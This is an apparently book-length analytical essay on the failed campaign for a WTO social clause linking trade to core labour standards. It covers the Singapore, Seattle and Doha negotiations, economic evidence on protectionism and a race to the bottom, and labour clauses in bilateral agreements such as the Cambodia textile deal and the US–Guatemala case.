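3. A government that was making progress would get a date for another review. One that adamantly refused to cooperate would get a warning.
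4. If it still refused after a reasonable period, the case would go to the WTO, whose members would decide on a joint trade response.

Under the ICFTU's plan, a government could avoid penalties at any stage by cooperating. The ICFTU hoped this would reassure countries worried about protectionism, and argued that a common procedure was safer for them than sanctions that importing countries imposed on their own. But the plan left the final decision to trade officials. Brazil had already objected to a similar idea in the ILO debate, arguing that commercial interests would inevitably influence which countries faced penalties.

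For the Singapore conference, the unions asked only for a working party to study the subject. The United States had made much the same request in an informal paper of 15 May. The paper proposed a declaration that would create no enforceable obligations, followed by a working party that would report to a later conference. It limited the subject to core labour standards to keep wages out of the discussion.

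According to Raghavan's *South Countries Oppose Social Clause at WTO* (1996), the south-east Asian countries, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and India opposed the clause at a meeting in Geneva in June. Japan would accept a declaration but not a working party, and the European Union was undecided. US officials said they needed the declaration for Congress in an election year. One diplomat from a developing country predicted that the Americans would return in a year or two and say that Congress now wanted to know how the WTO was carrying out the declaration.

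### The Singapore Declaration

The WTO's director-general, Renato Ruggiero, included labour in his November draft for Singapore, although members had not agreed to include it. SUNS's *Declaration by the Singapore Ministerial Conference* (1996) described the draft's wording on labour. That wording changed considerably before ministers adopted it on 13 December as paragraph 4 of the WTO's *Singapore Ministerial Declaration* (1996).

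| Subject | November draft, as SUNS described it | Paragraph 4 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The ILO | Support for its work on core labour standards | The same support, and recognition as "the competent body to set and deal with" them |
| Protectionism | "protectionist measures should not be used to enforce labour standards" | "We reject the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes" |
| Low wages | The competitive advantage of low-wage countries "should not be put into question" | The comparative advantage of countries, particularly low-wage developing ones, "must in no way be put into question" |
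| WTO and ILO staff | No mention in SUNS's account | They "will continue their existing collaboration" |

Ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards in the first sentence of paragraph 4. The unions and the United States could count this as a gain, since trade ministers had never before stated this commitment in the GATT or the WTO. But the ministers did not list the standards or mention any ILO convention, and they created no working party.

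Developing countries won most of the rest. Ministers called the ILO the competent body, which gave developing countries a text to cite whenever someone raised labour at the WTO. Ministers also said that trade liberalisation and growth would help improve labour standards, implying that the WTO was already helping by opening markets.

The sentence on protectionism was weaker. SUNS had complained that the November wording might allow trade measures to enforce labour standards as long as nobody could call them protectionist. The final wording left a similar gap, because a government could always claim a better purpose. The next clause of paragraph 4 protected exporters more firmly because it did not limit comparative advantage to the "legitimate" kind, as the United States had proposed in its May paper. That word would have left room to argue that an advantage gained by suppressing unions did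 not count.

Several developing countries insisted on the word "existing" because they did not want Ruggiero and Hansenne to start joint projects of their own.

Opponents of the social clause disagreed about where to put the language on labour. India and a few others felt safer with it in the Declaration, and Malaysia's trade minister, Rafidah Aziz, helped to persuade governments that this would settle the matter. Pakistan and Egypt feared that any mention of labour in the Declaration would give the WTO a basis for taking up labour issues, so they wanted it only in the chair's closing statement.

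The chair, Singapore's trade minister Yeo Cheow Tong, won over the doubters by assuring delegates that paragraph 4 did not put the link between trade and labour standards on the WTO's agenda, and that there was "no authorization in the text for any new work on this issue". Raghavan (1996) reported that Pakistan and some others insisted he repeat the assurances in open session, and that he did. But the promise of no new work on labour was in a chair's text, and Yeo had argued for using the Declaration on the grounds that a chair's text lacked its political force.

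The acting US trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, told reporters after the conference that Yeo's statement was his own opinion and that only the Declaration was binding. She also said that nobody wanted to question "genuine comparative advantage", which restored much the same qualification that paragraph 4 had left out.

Khor (1997), in *The WTO and the Battle Over Labor Standards*, reports that others disagreed just as widely. Rafidah said there would be "no more talk of labour standards in the WTO". France's trade minister, Yves Galland, said the debate would "never go away". The ICFTU claimed that ministers had for the first time "committed the WTO to core labour standards". On the text alone, Rafidah had the better case, but paragraph 4 could not stop a government from raising the subject again.

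The developing countries may also have made concessions in return for their victory. Ministers at Singapore created working groups on investment and competition policy, which many developing countries had opposed, and another on openness in government purchasing. Panagariya writes in *Trade-Labour Link* that the main opponents of linkage dropped their objections to the investment group in return for sending labour standards to the ILO. Khor, who directed the Third World Network, a campaigning group based in Malaysia, describes something closer to a retreat than an exchange. Ruggiero and Yeo moved the real bargaining into an informal group of 30 of the 127 members. Malaysia had been one of the toughest opponents, but it began to suggest changes to the texts on new issues, and other governments followed.

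### Seattle and Doha

In Geneva in 1998, President Clinton called for the WTO and the ILO to work together on core labour standards. The United States resumed submitting labour proposals to the WTO in January 1999, and by November it was formally asking ministers to set up a Working Group on Trade and Labour at their Seattle conference at the end of that month. The group would report within two years and cover six issues, including employment and social protection as well as core labour standards (Khor 1999, *US Proposes WTO Working Group on Trade and Labour*). This was a broader subject than the one developing countries had rejected three years earlier.

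In a letter that the WTO (1999) circulated in early November, the European Union proposed what looked like a compromise, a permanent forum that the WTO and the ILO would run jointly. Norway, Switzerland, Canada, New Zealand and Australia supported the idea, some reluctantly. Third World Network reported that the developing countries in the private consultations rejected both proposals, and that Pakistan warned bringing labour into the WTO would wreck the Seattle conference and the WTO itself.

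On 30 November, while protesters blocked the streets of Seattle, Clinton gave a telephone interview to the city's *Post-Intelligencer*. Asked about sanctions against countries that violated core labour standards, he said that a WTO working group should develop the standards and that every trade agreement should then include them. He would "ultimately" favour sanctions for violating any provision of such an agreement. The exchange is in the White House's *Remarks by the President in Telephone Interview with Seattle Post-Intelligencer* (1999).

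Two of Clinton's other answers can't have helped. He said that rich countries should not buy from countries whose workers suffered from "lack of a living income", although the United States had spent years promising that wages were not at issue. When the reporter asked whether leaders of developing countries were right to see the proposal as a way to keep their countries poor, he said he didn't think so, but that "it certainly could be used that way".

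Clinton's staff tried to repair the damage two days later. Gene Sperling, his economic adviser, told reporters that the working group would only analyse the subject and make recommendations. When reporters asked him twice whether the group could agree to leave sanctions out, he replied that there was no reason to limit what it might discuss or recommend, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Labor Alexis Herman and National Economic Advisor* (1999). American unions had asked the administration not to rule anything out.

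Thailand's commerce minister, Supachai Panitchpakdi, said Clinton's position could make some ministers walk away from a new trade round, the US broadcaster PBS (1999) reported. India said it would reject both the American and European plans. The conference ended on 3 December without launching a round or agreeing on labour.

Clinton's remark made compromise on labour much harder. A minister who had been willing to accept a harmless study group would now have had to explain at home why the American president expected it to lead to sanctions. But Panagariya probably gives the remark too much weight in believing that it instantly united the major developing countries and ensured the conference would fail. These countries had rejected both proposals before Clinton spoke, and ministers were also stuck on farm subsidies and anti-dumping rules. Some delegates thought they could have finished a declaration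 with more time.

At Doha in November 2001, ministers reaffirmed the Singapore Declaration on labour and did not reopen the argument. Zandvliet notes that members have not agreed on even the most minimal proposal since.

### Why the opposition succeeded

The WTO's consensus rule mattered most at the start. At Marrakesh, the ICFTU counted thirty governments willing or half-willing to discuss a social clause and twenty-two opposed. A majority vote might have produced a working party in 1994, though the count left out most of the 125 participants. By 1999 more than a hundred WTO members were developing countries, so supporters would probably have lost even a majority vote.

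The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not prevent a working group on investment. The outcomes at Singapore differed partly because the two proposals had different backers. The European Union, Japan and Canada all pushed for investment talks. On labour, France and Norway supported the United States, but Britain, Australia, Germany and Switzerland helped the developing countries. American employers had also told the ILO that they would fight their own government over linking trade to labour standards, so US negotiators were pressing for something many of their exporters did not want.

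These divisions had narrowed by Seattle. The European Union had a common position, and several other rich countries supported it. The proposal failed anyway, which suggests that the developing countries could have won in 1996 without their rich allies, though perhaps with more difficulty.

The developing countries' unity is more surprising, because their interests were not all the same. The ICFTU argued that low labour standards in developing countries most threatened other developing countries, since they competed with one another at similar levels of productivity. Costa Rica, for example, was proud of having had advanced labour laws for more than half a century and might have welcomed a floor under its rivals' standards. But its government told the Seattle conference that labour issues belonged in the ILO and that a WTO rule could serve protectionist purposes (WTO 1999).

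Costa Rica could say this alongside governments that jailed trade unionists because the coalition's members had to agree only on which organisation should deal with labour standards, not on how to treat workers. The coalition did not visibly split, although in June 1996 the United States and Norway thought that Uruguay and Tunisia showed some understanding, and in 1998 Nelson Mandela told the WTO that there could be "no refusal to discuss" labour standards.

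Distrust helped hold the coalition together. Many governments were still struggling to carry out their Uruguay Round commitments, and the greater access to rich countries' markets that they expected in return was years away. So they paid more attention to where each American proposal might lead than to its modest wording. The diplomat in Geneva had predicted that the 1996 declaration would be used to justify a further step, and Clinton's interview then confirmed this.

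The social clause's supporters may have made their worst mistake by offering developing countries almost nothing in return for accepting it. WTO agreements are usually packages, in which a government accepts something unpopular to get something its voters want. Saboia pointed out in 1994 that when European countries integrated their economies, the poorer ones got large sums of money and access to the others' labour markets. In 1904 France got Italy to promise to enforce labour laws by offering benefits to Italian workers in France.

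The ICFTU called for technical and financial help, and the United States raised its annual contribution to the ILO's child labour programme from $3 million to $30 million. CUTS, an Indian consumer group that Panagariya cites, estimated that sending all of India's child workers to school would cost $12 billion to $18 billion a year. In the interview where he brought up sanctions, Clinton was also asked what the United States would give up at Seattle. He mentioned general tariff cuts and faster market access for countries with "responsible policies". He refused to give up America's anti-dumping laws, the subject other governments most wanted to discuss. These laws allow the United States to put extra duties on imports it considers unfairly cheap.

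## Was the social clause protectionism in disguise?

Governments that jailed trade unionists had an obvious interest in calling the social clause protectionist, but many economists with no such interest agreed with them. Mehta (1999) published their case in *Enough Is Enough* less than three months before the Seattle conference. Pradeep Mehta, who ran the Indian consumer group CUTS, had drafted the Third World Intellectuals and NGOs' Statement Against Linkage with four others, including the Columbia University trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati. More than a hundred people, many of them academic economists, signed it before it appeared in print. They wanted to show that opposition to linkage did not come only from companies and "malign governments".

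### The case against linkage

Opponents of linkage usually begin by arguing that wages in poor countries are low because workers there produce less per hour. Suppose a worker in Germany makes ten shirts an hour and a worker in Bangladesh, with older machines and frequent power cuts, makes two. The Bangladeshi factory can match the German one's labour cost per shirt only if it pays a fifth of the German wage or less. A rule that brought the two wages closer would close the Bangladeshi factory rather than make the competition fairer. Shorter hours and safer buildings can also raise labour costs, which matters most to countries that export clothes, shoes and other goods that need many unskilled workers.

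Trade penalties could also hurt the workers they are meant to help. If a tariff cuts orders for shirts, the factory lays off some of its garment workers, who may have to go back to farm work or domestic service for less money. The American trade economist Paul Krugman made this argument in "In Praise of Cheap Labor", a 1997 article in *Slate*. He described families who lived on a rubbish dump in Manila because scavenging there paid better than anything else open to them. He argued that a badly paid factory job was an improvement on scavenging, and that Western critics had no realistic plan for providing better jobs.

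This argument depends on workers having chosen the job, so it doesn't apply to forced labour. It applies only partly to children, since they rarely choose for themselves. But a child who loses a factory job may end up in more dangerous work, as opponents of sanctions said had happened in Bangladesh in the 1990s.

The 1999 statement did not call everyone who supported linkage a protectionist. It praised human rights campaigners who sincerely wanted better conditions abroad, but predicted that lobbies seeking protection would decide which abuses counted. It noted that child labour was on the agenda, while sweatshops in the American clothing industry and the near-slavery of some migrants on American farms were not. Only about 12 per cent of American workers belonged to a union, which the statement blamed partly on laws that let employers replace strikers. It also pointed out that nobody proposed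 trade penalties against the United States for allowing the execution of juvenile offenders, although this would be much easier to end than child labour in India.

The drafters overstated this point. The ICFTU's plan included freedom of association and applied to every WTO member, so it could have covered American strike law. But Bangladesh would have gained little from a right to complain about the United States, because higher Bangladeshi tariffs would hardly hurt American exporters, while an American tariff could ruin a Bangladeshi industry. So most of the penalties that mattered would have fallen on poor countries, even if the rules treated every country the same.

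Mehta and his co-drafters compared linkage to trying to kill two birds with one stone. They argued that a WTO that tried to liberalise trade and improve working conditions would do both badly, because trade negotiators would bargain over workers' rights as they did over everything else. They wanted the ILO to publish an annual review of each country's labour record instead, and thought exposure alone could be powerful. The ILO's enforcement had been weak long before the United States left the organisation for a few years in the 1970s, though they blamed the United States for the ILO's weakness.

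The WTO's agreement on patents and other intellectual property gave them a better historical argument. Rich countries had called intellectual property "trade-related" and pushed the agreement through the Uruguay Round over the objections of developing countries. The drafters considered tariff cuts good for every country that made them, while the patent rules mainly moved income from poor countries to rich ones. Campaigners in rich countries then argued that the WTO had made such rules for corporations and should do the same for labour and the environment. Governments that had just lost the argument over patents had good reason to refuse even a study group on labour.

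### The case for linkage

Supporters of a social clause replied that core labour standards are rights and do not set wages. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, went further in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997). He argued that a country could reasonably object to an import for the same reasons that it banned a practice at home. American law, for example, would stop a company from saving money by making its staff work twelve-hour days for less than the minimum wage. But the company could have the work done under the same conditions abroad and import the product, and its American workers would still lose their jobs.

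The Strategist's *Can trade agreements be a friend to labour?* proposed a safeguard against "social dumping", which would stop poor labour practices in exporting countries from undermining conditions in the importing one. The aim was to defend the importing country's own social rules, which is different from helping workers abroad. The article conceded that a badly designed safeguard might lead to too much protectionism. The safeguard would at least make clear whom it protected, but it would do little for a garment worker in Dhaka, and Bhagwati would presumably have called it the kind of protectionism he was warning about.

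Anita Chan and Robert Ross, two academics who studied labour in the clothing trade, argued in a 2003 article on trade without a social clause that poor exporters mostly compete with one another, a point the ICFTU also made. They thought the quarrel between rich and poor countries overlooked this. A clothing factory in Mexico is more likely to lose an order to China than to Ohio. On this view, Mexican workers had more to gain from a social clause than American workers, who had already lost most of these jobs.

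Higher standards may also cost less than opponents assume. *Labor clauses in trade agreements* (Carrère, Olarreaga and Raess, 2021) cites a study of Cambodian clothing factories that found those complying with labour standards were more likely to stay in business. Compliance may have made workers more productive, or well-managed factories may have been better at both complying and surviving.

Supporters also expected exporters to lose some customers over abuses. Khor reports that after the Singapore conference, the ICFTU promised to make sure shoppers knew they could refuse products carrying what it called the "label of repression". If enough did, an exporter might welcome an international rule as evidence that its factories met decent standards. Carrère and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as a third of people in developed countries care about fair trade in this sense, and a study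 in which exporters that met social standards received modestly larger orders. But they doubt that shoppers know which countries have signed which agreements. They think importing companies worried about their reputations matter more, and those companies can send their own inspectors without a trade agreement.

ITCILO makes a more tactical argument. The United States could already restrict imports over labour conditions on its own authority, and domestic politics often drove its decisions. Developing countries that refused to discuss a common rule might therefore have been helping the protectionists, since agreed standards would have limited what Washington could do alone. The forced-labour tariffs that the United States turned to in 2026 give this argument some support. But it assumes that a powerful country would have given up its own measures once it had a social clause, and nobody in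 Washington had offered to do that.

### Could existing WTO rules do the job?

The American trade economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger accepted that trade could tempt governments to weaken labour standards, but they didn't think the WTO needed a social clause to prevent it. Their 2001 paper, *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, starts from the reason governments sign trade agreements. When a country raises a tariff, foreign exporters usually have to lower their prices to keep selling there, so they bear part of the cost. The country's government ignores this cost and sets the tariff too high. Governments correct this by exchanging tariff cuts in trade agreements.

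A government that has promised a low tariff can still restore some of the protection it gave up by relaxing labour standards in an industry that competes with imports. The industry's costs then fall, much as they would with a subsidy, and foreign exporters lose sales.

Suppose country A has promised country B to keep its steel tariff at or below 20 per cent. At a world price of $50 a unit, A buys 100 units a year from B. Then A lets its own steel mills ignore the legal limit on working hours. Their production costs fall, so A now wants only 90 units from B at the same price.

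| | A's labour standard | A's tariff | Units A would import at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Enforced | 20% | 100 |
| A relaxes the standard | Relaxed | 20% | 90 |
| A cuts the tariff | Relaxed | 14% | 100 |

A has kept its promise on tariffs, but B's exporters have lost a tenth of their sales. WTO rules allow B to bring a "non-violation complaint", which doesn't require A to have broken a rule. B has to show that A took a step B could not reasonably have expected when the two negotiated, and that this step reduced the value of A's tariff promise. A can settle the complaint by lowering its steel tariff until it would again buy 100 units at $50. If A offers nothing, B may withdraw a concession of similar value, for example by raising its own tariff on something A exports.

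A can still run its steel mills as it likes, but it can no longer make B bear the consequences. If A expects a complaint, relaxing the standard gains it no protection, so it will do so only if it prefers the lower standard for other reasons. Bagwell and Staiger conclude that governments could reach efficient standards while negotiating only about tariffs, provided the WTO made one change.

In *It's a Question of Market Access*, Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger propose a change to trade rules for countries that want to raise their standards. They imagine a country, Pooria, that has promised a wheat tariff of no more than 20 per cent and imports half its wheat. Pooria decides to guarantee core labour rights, which makes its farms less productive, so it would need a tariff of 28 per cent to keep imports at the same level. Under existing rules it would have to compensate its trading partners for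 the increase, so it might leave its standards alone, an effect known as regulatory chill. Bagwell and colleagues would let Pooria raise the tariff without compensation, because foreign farmers would sell as much as before.

This is an elegant answer to a narrower problem than the one the unions had in mind. In the model, governments care about each other's standards only because of trade. If people in B are upset about how A's steelworkers are treated, a lower steel tariff doesn't address their concern. Bagwell and colleagues acknowledge this and say B would then need some influence over A's labour laws. They give the same answer for pollution that damages the ozone layer, and it would also apply to an unsafe AI model that caused harm abroad. They would generally have governments negotiate such matters outside the WTO.

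Efficiency in this model is also measured by the governments' own aims, so a dictator who bans trade unions because they threaten his rule may be choosing efficiently, whatever the workers think.

Non-violation complaints also deal with changes, but much of the anger behind the social clause was about long-standing conditions. If a government was already suppressing unions when it joined the WTO, its partners knew that when they negotiated and have not lost any benefit they expected from the deal.

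The steel example also concerns an industry that competes with imports, whereas the campaign for a social clause was mostly about factories that exported. When an exporting country lets its factories lower labour standards, other exporters lose, but the importing country gets cheaper goods and, in the simplest version of the model, has no commercial reason to complain. Bagwell and colleagues show that two countries selling to the same customer may each relax standards to undercut the other, which supports Chan and Ross's account of Mexico and China. Both exporters would gain from a common floor, but their customer would pay more. This almost reverses the charge of protectionism, since consumers in rich countries would be paying for better conditions in poor ones. Bagwell and colleagues consider competition between exporters a weaker reason for an international agreement, because the importing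 country would lose from it. One exporter could in theory bring a non-violation complaint against another, but no government had ever tried.

Governments have seldom used these complaints. Only 14 of more than 250 disputes between 1947 and 1995 centred on them, according to Bagwell and Staiger, and none explicitly concerned labour or the environment. The effects are hard to prove, because B would have to show that it lost those ten units to longer working hours in A's mills and not to better furnaces. Even if B won, A would not have to enforce the limit on hours again. The threat of a complaint might still deter some governments, but there is little sign that labour ministries worry about it.

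### Have countries raced to the bottom?

If weak core standards gave exporters a large advantage, countries with weak standards should export more. In 1996 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, compared countries' export performance with their respect for core standards, above all freedom of association. It found no evidence that countries with low standards did better. According to Carrère and colleagues, most later studies of standards and trade have also found no significant effect, though at least one did. An advantage in labour-intensive goods such as clothing might not show up in a country's total exports.

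Both sides could use this result. If low standards bring little advantage, they do little harm to rich countries, which then have a weak case for penalties. But poor countries would also lose little by raising their standards, which weakens the claim that a social clause would take away their comparative advantage.

Governments might still race to the bottom if they believed that low standards attracted business. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) tested whether one country's standards follow those of others, using an index of union rights in 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. The index covers 37 kinds of violation, such as bans on strikes, and separates what the law allows from what happens in practice. For each country, the paper calculated the average standard in all the others, giving more weight to larger economies. When that average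 fell by one standard deviation, the country lowered its own standards by an estimated 3.8 per cent.

The link was stronger for practice than for law. Governments seemed to compete by failing to enforce their labour laws, not by repealing them, which fits the ILO's experience of countries that ratify conventions and then ignore them. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and reports the strongest effect among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

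Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, thought such findings were premature. A positive link could mean that countries copy one another's improvements, so they looked only at cases where conditions among a country's rivals had got worse. They also objected to using the size of an economy to identify rivals, because a large economy may sell different goods. Their own measure gave more weight to countries that exported similar products, and more still to those that exported a lot of them. By this measure, China is a much more important competitor for Cambodia than Cambodia is for China.

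They found no race to the bottom. In 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, the estimated effect of rivals' worsening practices was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a different index covering 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, the estimate was slightly negative and also insignificant. They found no regulatory chill either. One of their many alternative tests gave weak support for a race, but its product categories were so broad that wood and steel were in the same one.

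Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition for export customers. A government may well try harder to attract a new factory than to make its exports slightly cheaper. Researchers also disagree about whether high standards deter investors. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied only union rights, so hours, wages and safety might have followed a different course. On exports, though, theirs is the more careful test. Working conditions did worsen in many countries during these decades, but competition between exporters, one of the main reasons supporters gave for a social clause, doesn't seem to explain it.

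### Do labour clauses reduce poor countries' exports?

The WTO never adopted a social clause, so nobody can measure how one would have affected trade. But many smaller trade agreements do have labour clauses. If these clauses were protectionism in disguise, they ought to reduce exports from poor countries to rich ones.

Carrère and colleagues examined 437 trade agreements signed after 1990, of which 169 had a labour clause by 2014. They tested whether country pairs whose agreement had a labour clause traded more or less in manufactured goods than pairs whose agreement had none. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the distance between them and whether they share a language or a border, and which controls for anything that affects all of a country's trade in a given year.

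On average the clause made no significant difference to exports. But exports from low- and middle-income countries to high-income ones were about 36 per cent larger with the clause (the estimated coefficient in the logarithmic model was 0.308, and e^0.308 − 1 ≈ 0.36). The gain was larger where the exporter's record on workers' rights was much worse than the importer's. This is the opposite of what Bhagwati's argument would predict.

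The result looks less reassuring once the clauses are divided by type. The figures below again cover exports from poorer to richer countries, compared with those under agreements that have no labour clause. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients in the same way.

| Type of labour clause | Coefficient | Implied difference in exports | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strong enforcement nor deep cooperation | 0.244 | +28% | Yes |
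| Deep cooperation only | 1.315 | +272% | Yes |
| Strong enforcement only | −0.313 | −27% | No |
| Strong enforcement and deep cooperation | −0.190 | −17% | No |

"Deep cooperation" means technical help and a permanent body to oversee the clause, with room for unions, employers or other outsiders. The estimate that such arrangements nearly quadruple a country's exports is hard to believe. Only about ten agreements between richer and poorer countries were of this type, and they may have had something else in common that the model did not account for. Carrère and colleagues wanted to compare the same agreements before and after they gained a clause, but only six had changed.

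The social clause that developing countries defeated would have been in one of the bottom two rows, because its supporters wanted penalties. The estimates in both rows are negative, but too imprecise to show that exports fell. They also provide little evidence about the effect of using penalties, because governments had almost never invoked them. So the finding that labour clauses are associated with larger exports mostly concerns clauses that developing countries had much less reason to fear.

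Newer work also casts doubt on the 36 per cent figure. LeClercq, Robertson and Samaan (2024), in *Labor provisions in trade agreements*, classified the labour clauses in all regional agreements notified to the WTO from the 1990s to February 2016. They used stricter legal definitions and updated statistical methods, and accounted for other ambitious provisions that tend to appear in the same agreements. They found no robust evidence that labour clauses increased or reduced trade.

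However, a 2014 study of 103 countries by Isao Kamata, described in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026), found that agreements with labour clauses raised workers' earnings in middle-income countries but appeared to lower trade. Opponents had predicted roughly this trade-off, but it did not show up in low-income countries, where they had most expected it.

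Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's findings may explain why most studies find so little effect on trade. In 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021, binding labour clauses improved workers' rights in law but not in practice. If factories carry on much as before, their costs don't rise, so their exports shouldn't fall.

### Motive, effect and abuse

Critics who called the social clause protectionist could have meant that its supporters wanted protection, that it would reduce poor countries' exports, or that someone would eventually misuse it. Each claim needs its own evidence and can be true without the others.

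The motives were mixed. Carrère and colleagues cite research finding that trade agreements had stricter social clauses when import competition was strong and the wage gap between the partners was wide, as one would expect if protectionism played a part. They also cite surveys in which people in rich countries supported such clauses at least partly out of sincere concern for workers abroad. American employers, who might have welcomed protection, mostly opposed linking trade to labour standards. Protectionist motives would not settle whether the clause was a good idea, since a ban on forced labour may be right even if a textile union supports it to reduce imports.

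The evidence so far on economic effects favours supporters more than opponents, but it comes from clauses whose penalties governments hardly ever used. A WTO clause whose penalties were used regularly could have done more damage, depending on how often importing countries imposed them and against whom.

The fear of abuse was the best founded of the three. In 1987 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked the Reagan administration to withdraw tariff preferences from ten countries over workers' rights. ITCILO records that the administration withdrew them from Romania and Nicaragua and suspended Paraguay's. The administration decided that the other seven, including Guatemala, Haiti and South Korea, were taking steps to improve. The AFL-CIO accused it of punishing left-wing governments and going easy on right-wing ones. Paraguay was a right-wing dictatorship, so the accusation doesn't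 fit every case. But if the federation was broadly right, the abuse served American foreign policy more than American industry, and a rule against protectionism would not have covered it.

Rodrik was less worried about abuse. He argued in The Strategist that even the openly protectionist anti-dumping duties that WTO rules allow have not done much harm to world trade, and that they give political pressure an outlet. That may be true of world trade as a whole, but such duties could still hurt a small country that sells most of its exports to one customer.

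The risk of protectionism would have depended heavily on who judged the cases. At Singapore, ministers rejected the protectionist use of labour standards without saying who would decide what counted as protectionist. The ICFTU's plan to have ILO experts investigate first would have reduced the risk. But WTO members would still have chosen which offenders to punish, and the largest importers could have made the strongest threats.

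## Did labour clauses work when countries negotiated them outside the WTO?

After 1996, many governments that could not get a social clause through the WTO negotiated one with a willing partner instead. These clauses have improved conditions in some factories and changed some countries' laws, but the first complaint to reach a ruling failed after nine years. Much depended on the clause's wording and on whether anyone with power inside the country wanted the same reforms.

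### How labour clauses spread

The model for labour clauses outside the WTO was a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994. The side agreement listed eleven labour principles, but full dispute settlement covered only persistent failures to enforce rules on child labour, minimum wages or workplace safety. If a government let employers suppress unions, the most it faced was talks between ministers.

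By 2022, 113 of the 357 trade agreements in force and notified to the WTO had labour provisions (Corley-Coulibaly, Ebert and Sekerler Richiardi, *Integrating trade and decent work*, 2023). Canada, the European Union and the United States were parties to almost half of the 113. About 55 economies, including Bangladesh and India, had no such agreement, although India accepted a labour chapter in its 2025 deal with Britain. A study of 512 agreements found that binding commitments were increasingly common where at least one partner was European or from the Americas (Marceau, Walker and Oeschger, *The Evolution of Labour Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, 2023). African and Asia-Pacific countries remained cautious.

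Developing countries accepted labour clauses from individual trading partners after refusing them at the WTO, usually because the same agreement cut tariffs in a market they wanted to enter. They were also negotiating alone or in small groups, without the coalition that had protected them at Singapore and Seattle.

Promotional labour clauses rely on joint committees, technical help and public criticism, and a government that ignores them loses no trade benefits. Other clauses allow fines or higher tariffs. The United States and Canada have mostly preferred clauses with penalties, while the European Union has mostly preferred promotional ones. However, Damjanovic and de Sadeleer (2024), in *Labour Standards in International Trade Agreements*, describe the EU as moving towards sanctions, notably in its 2022 agreement with New Zealand.

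Many agreements contain two separate duties. A government promises to enforce its own labour laws, usually only where a failure would affect trade or investment. It also promises to respect its commitments as a member of the ILO, often with no mention of trade. That difference in wording later decided two major cases.

### Cambodia's quotas

The United States still limited clothing imports in the 1990s, so permission to sell more clothes there was valuable. A January 1999 textile agreement with Cambodia allowed the country's quotas to grow by 6 per cent a year, and by up to 14 per cent more if its factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and core labour standards. The United States decided on the bonus each year. It withheld the full bonus at first and raised the award as conditions improved.

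Neither country was well placed to judge those conditions. Cambodia had few labour inspectors and paid them badly, and exporters would have suspected American inspectors of working for American textile mills. The ILO agreed to inspect the factories, although it had always supervised governments and had never done factory inspections. Its monitors arrived unannounced with a checklist of several hundred items. They gave factories time to fix problems, then published the names of those that had failed to fix them.

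The bonus went to the whole industry, so a factory could have gained from other factories' improvements without making any of its own. To prevent this, Cambodia's government gave export quota only to factories that accepted the inspections.

Employment in Cambodia's garment industry roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004. Monitors found little child labour, and factories more reliably paid the wages they owed. Unions gained less. Employers kept dismissing organisers, and in January 2004 gunmen killed Chea Vichea, the country's best-known union leader. American limits on clothing from China and other rivals also contributed a lot to the growth in jobs, because they sent buyers looking for countries with unused quota.

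Those limits ended for WTO members in January 2005, and the bonus ended with them. Cambodia still required exporting factories to join the ILO's inspection programme, now called Better Factories Cambodia, and hoped that Western brands would pay for a cleaner reputation. The programme stopped naming individual offending factories in 2006 and resumed in 2014.

A 2012 study by Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown, Rajeev Dehejia and Raymond Robertson found from the monitors' factory records that compliance improved more slowly after the monitors stopped naming factories, but did not fall back to its starting level. Factories that supplied reputation-conscious brands did better throughout. Most of the gains therefore lasted after the reward ended. But the records cover pay slips and fire exits better than union rights, and many factories moved workers onto short-term contracts, which made it easier to get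 rid of union members.

### Guatemala and the effect on trade

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, which it had promised to do in a 2004 trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The United States asked for an arbitration panel in 2011, then suspended the case while Guatemala tried to carry out an eighteen-point plan. The panel ruled in June 2017.

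The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws. It found that employers at eight worksites had unlawfully dismissed 74 workers for organising unions, and that the authorities had not made the employers obey court orders to reinstate and compensate them. But the agreement prohibited such failures only when they formed "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The United States lost because it had not proved that Guatemala's failures met these conditions.

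Guatemala wanted proof that prices or trade flows had changed. The United States thought it enough to show that weak enforcement altered the conditions of competition. The panel rejected both positions and set its own test, which Ortino (2021), in *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report*, sets out in three parts:

1. The employer exported to another member of the agreement, or competed with imports from one.
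2. The failure to enforce the law had some effect on that employer.
3. The effect was large enough to give it a competitive advantage.

The clothing factories easily met the first part of the test. The rest was harder to show because the United States had no figures for what the employers owed the workers or how that compared with their total labour costs. If a factory with 1,000 workers ignores an order to pay seven of them, it saves at most 0.7 per cent of its wage bill. The larger gain, which does not appear in its accounts, comes from frightening the other 993 out of joining a union.

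The panel accepted this reasoning for one company, Avandia, which had dismissed the entire provisional committee of a new union. It inferred that Avandia had gained an advantage by removing the risk of collective bargaining for a long time. But one proven case did not amount to a recurring course of inaction, so Guatemala won.

Ortino finds the ruling unconvincing because the phrase "affecting trade" does not require the effect to have already happened, and because the agreement also aimed to protect workers' basic rights. Still, the phrase had to exclude something, and the panel could reasonably require more than a failure in an exporting industry. The unions were trying to protect workers' rights with a rule that the negotiators had written about competition.

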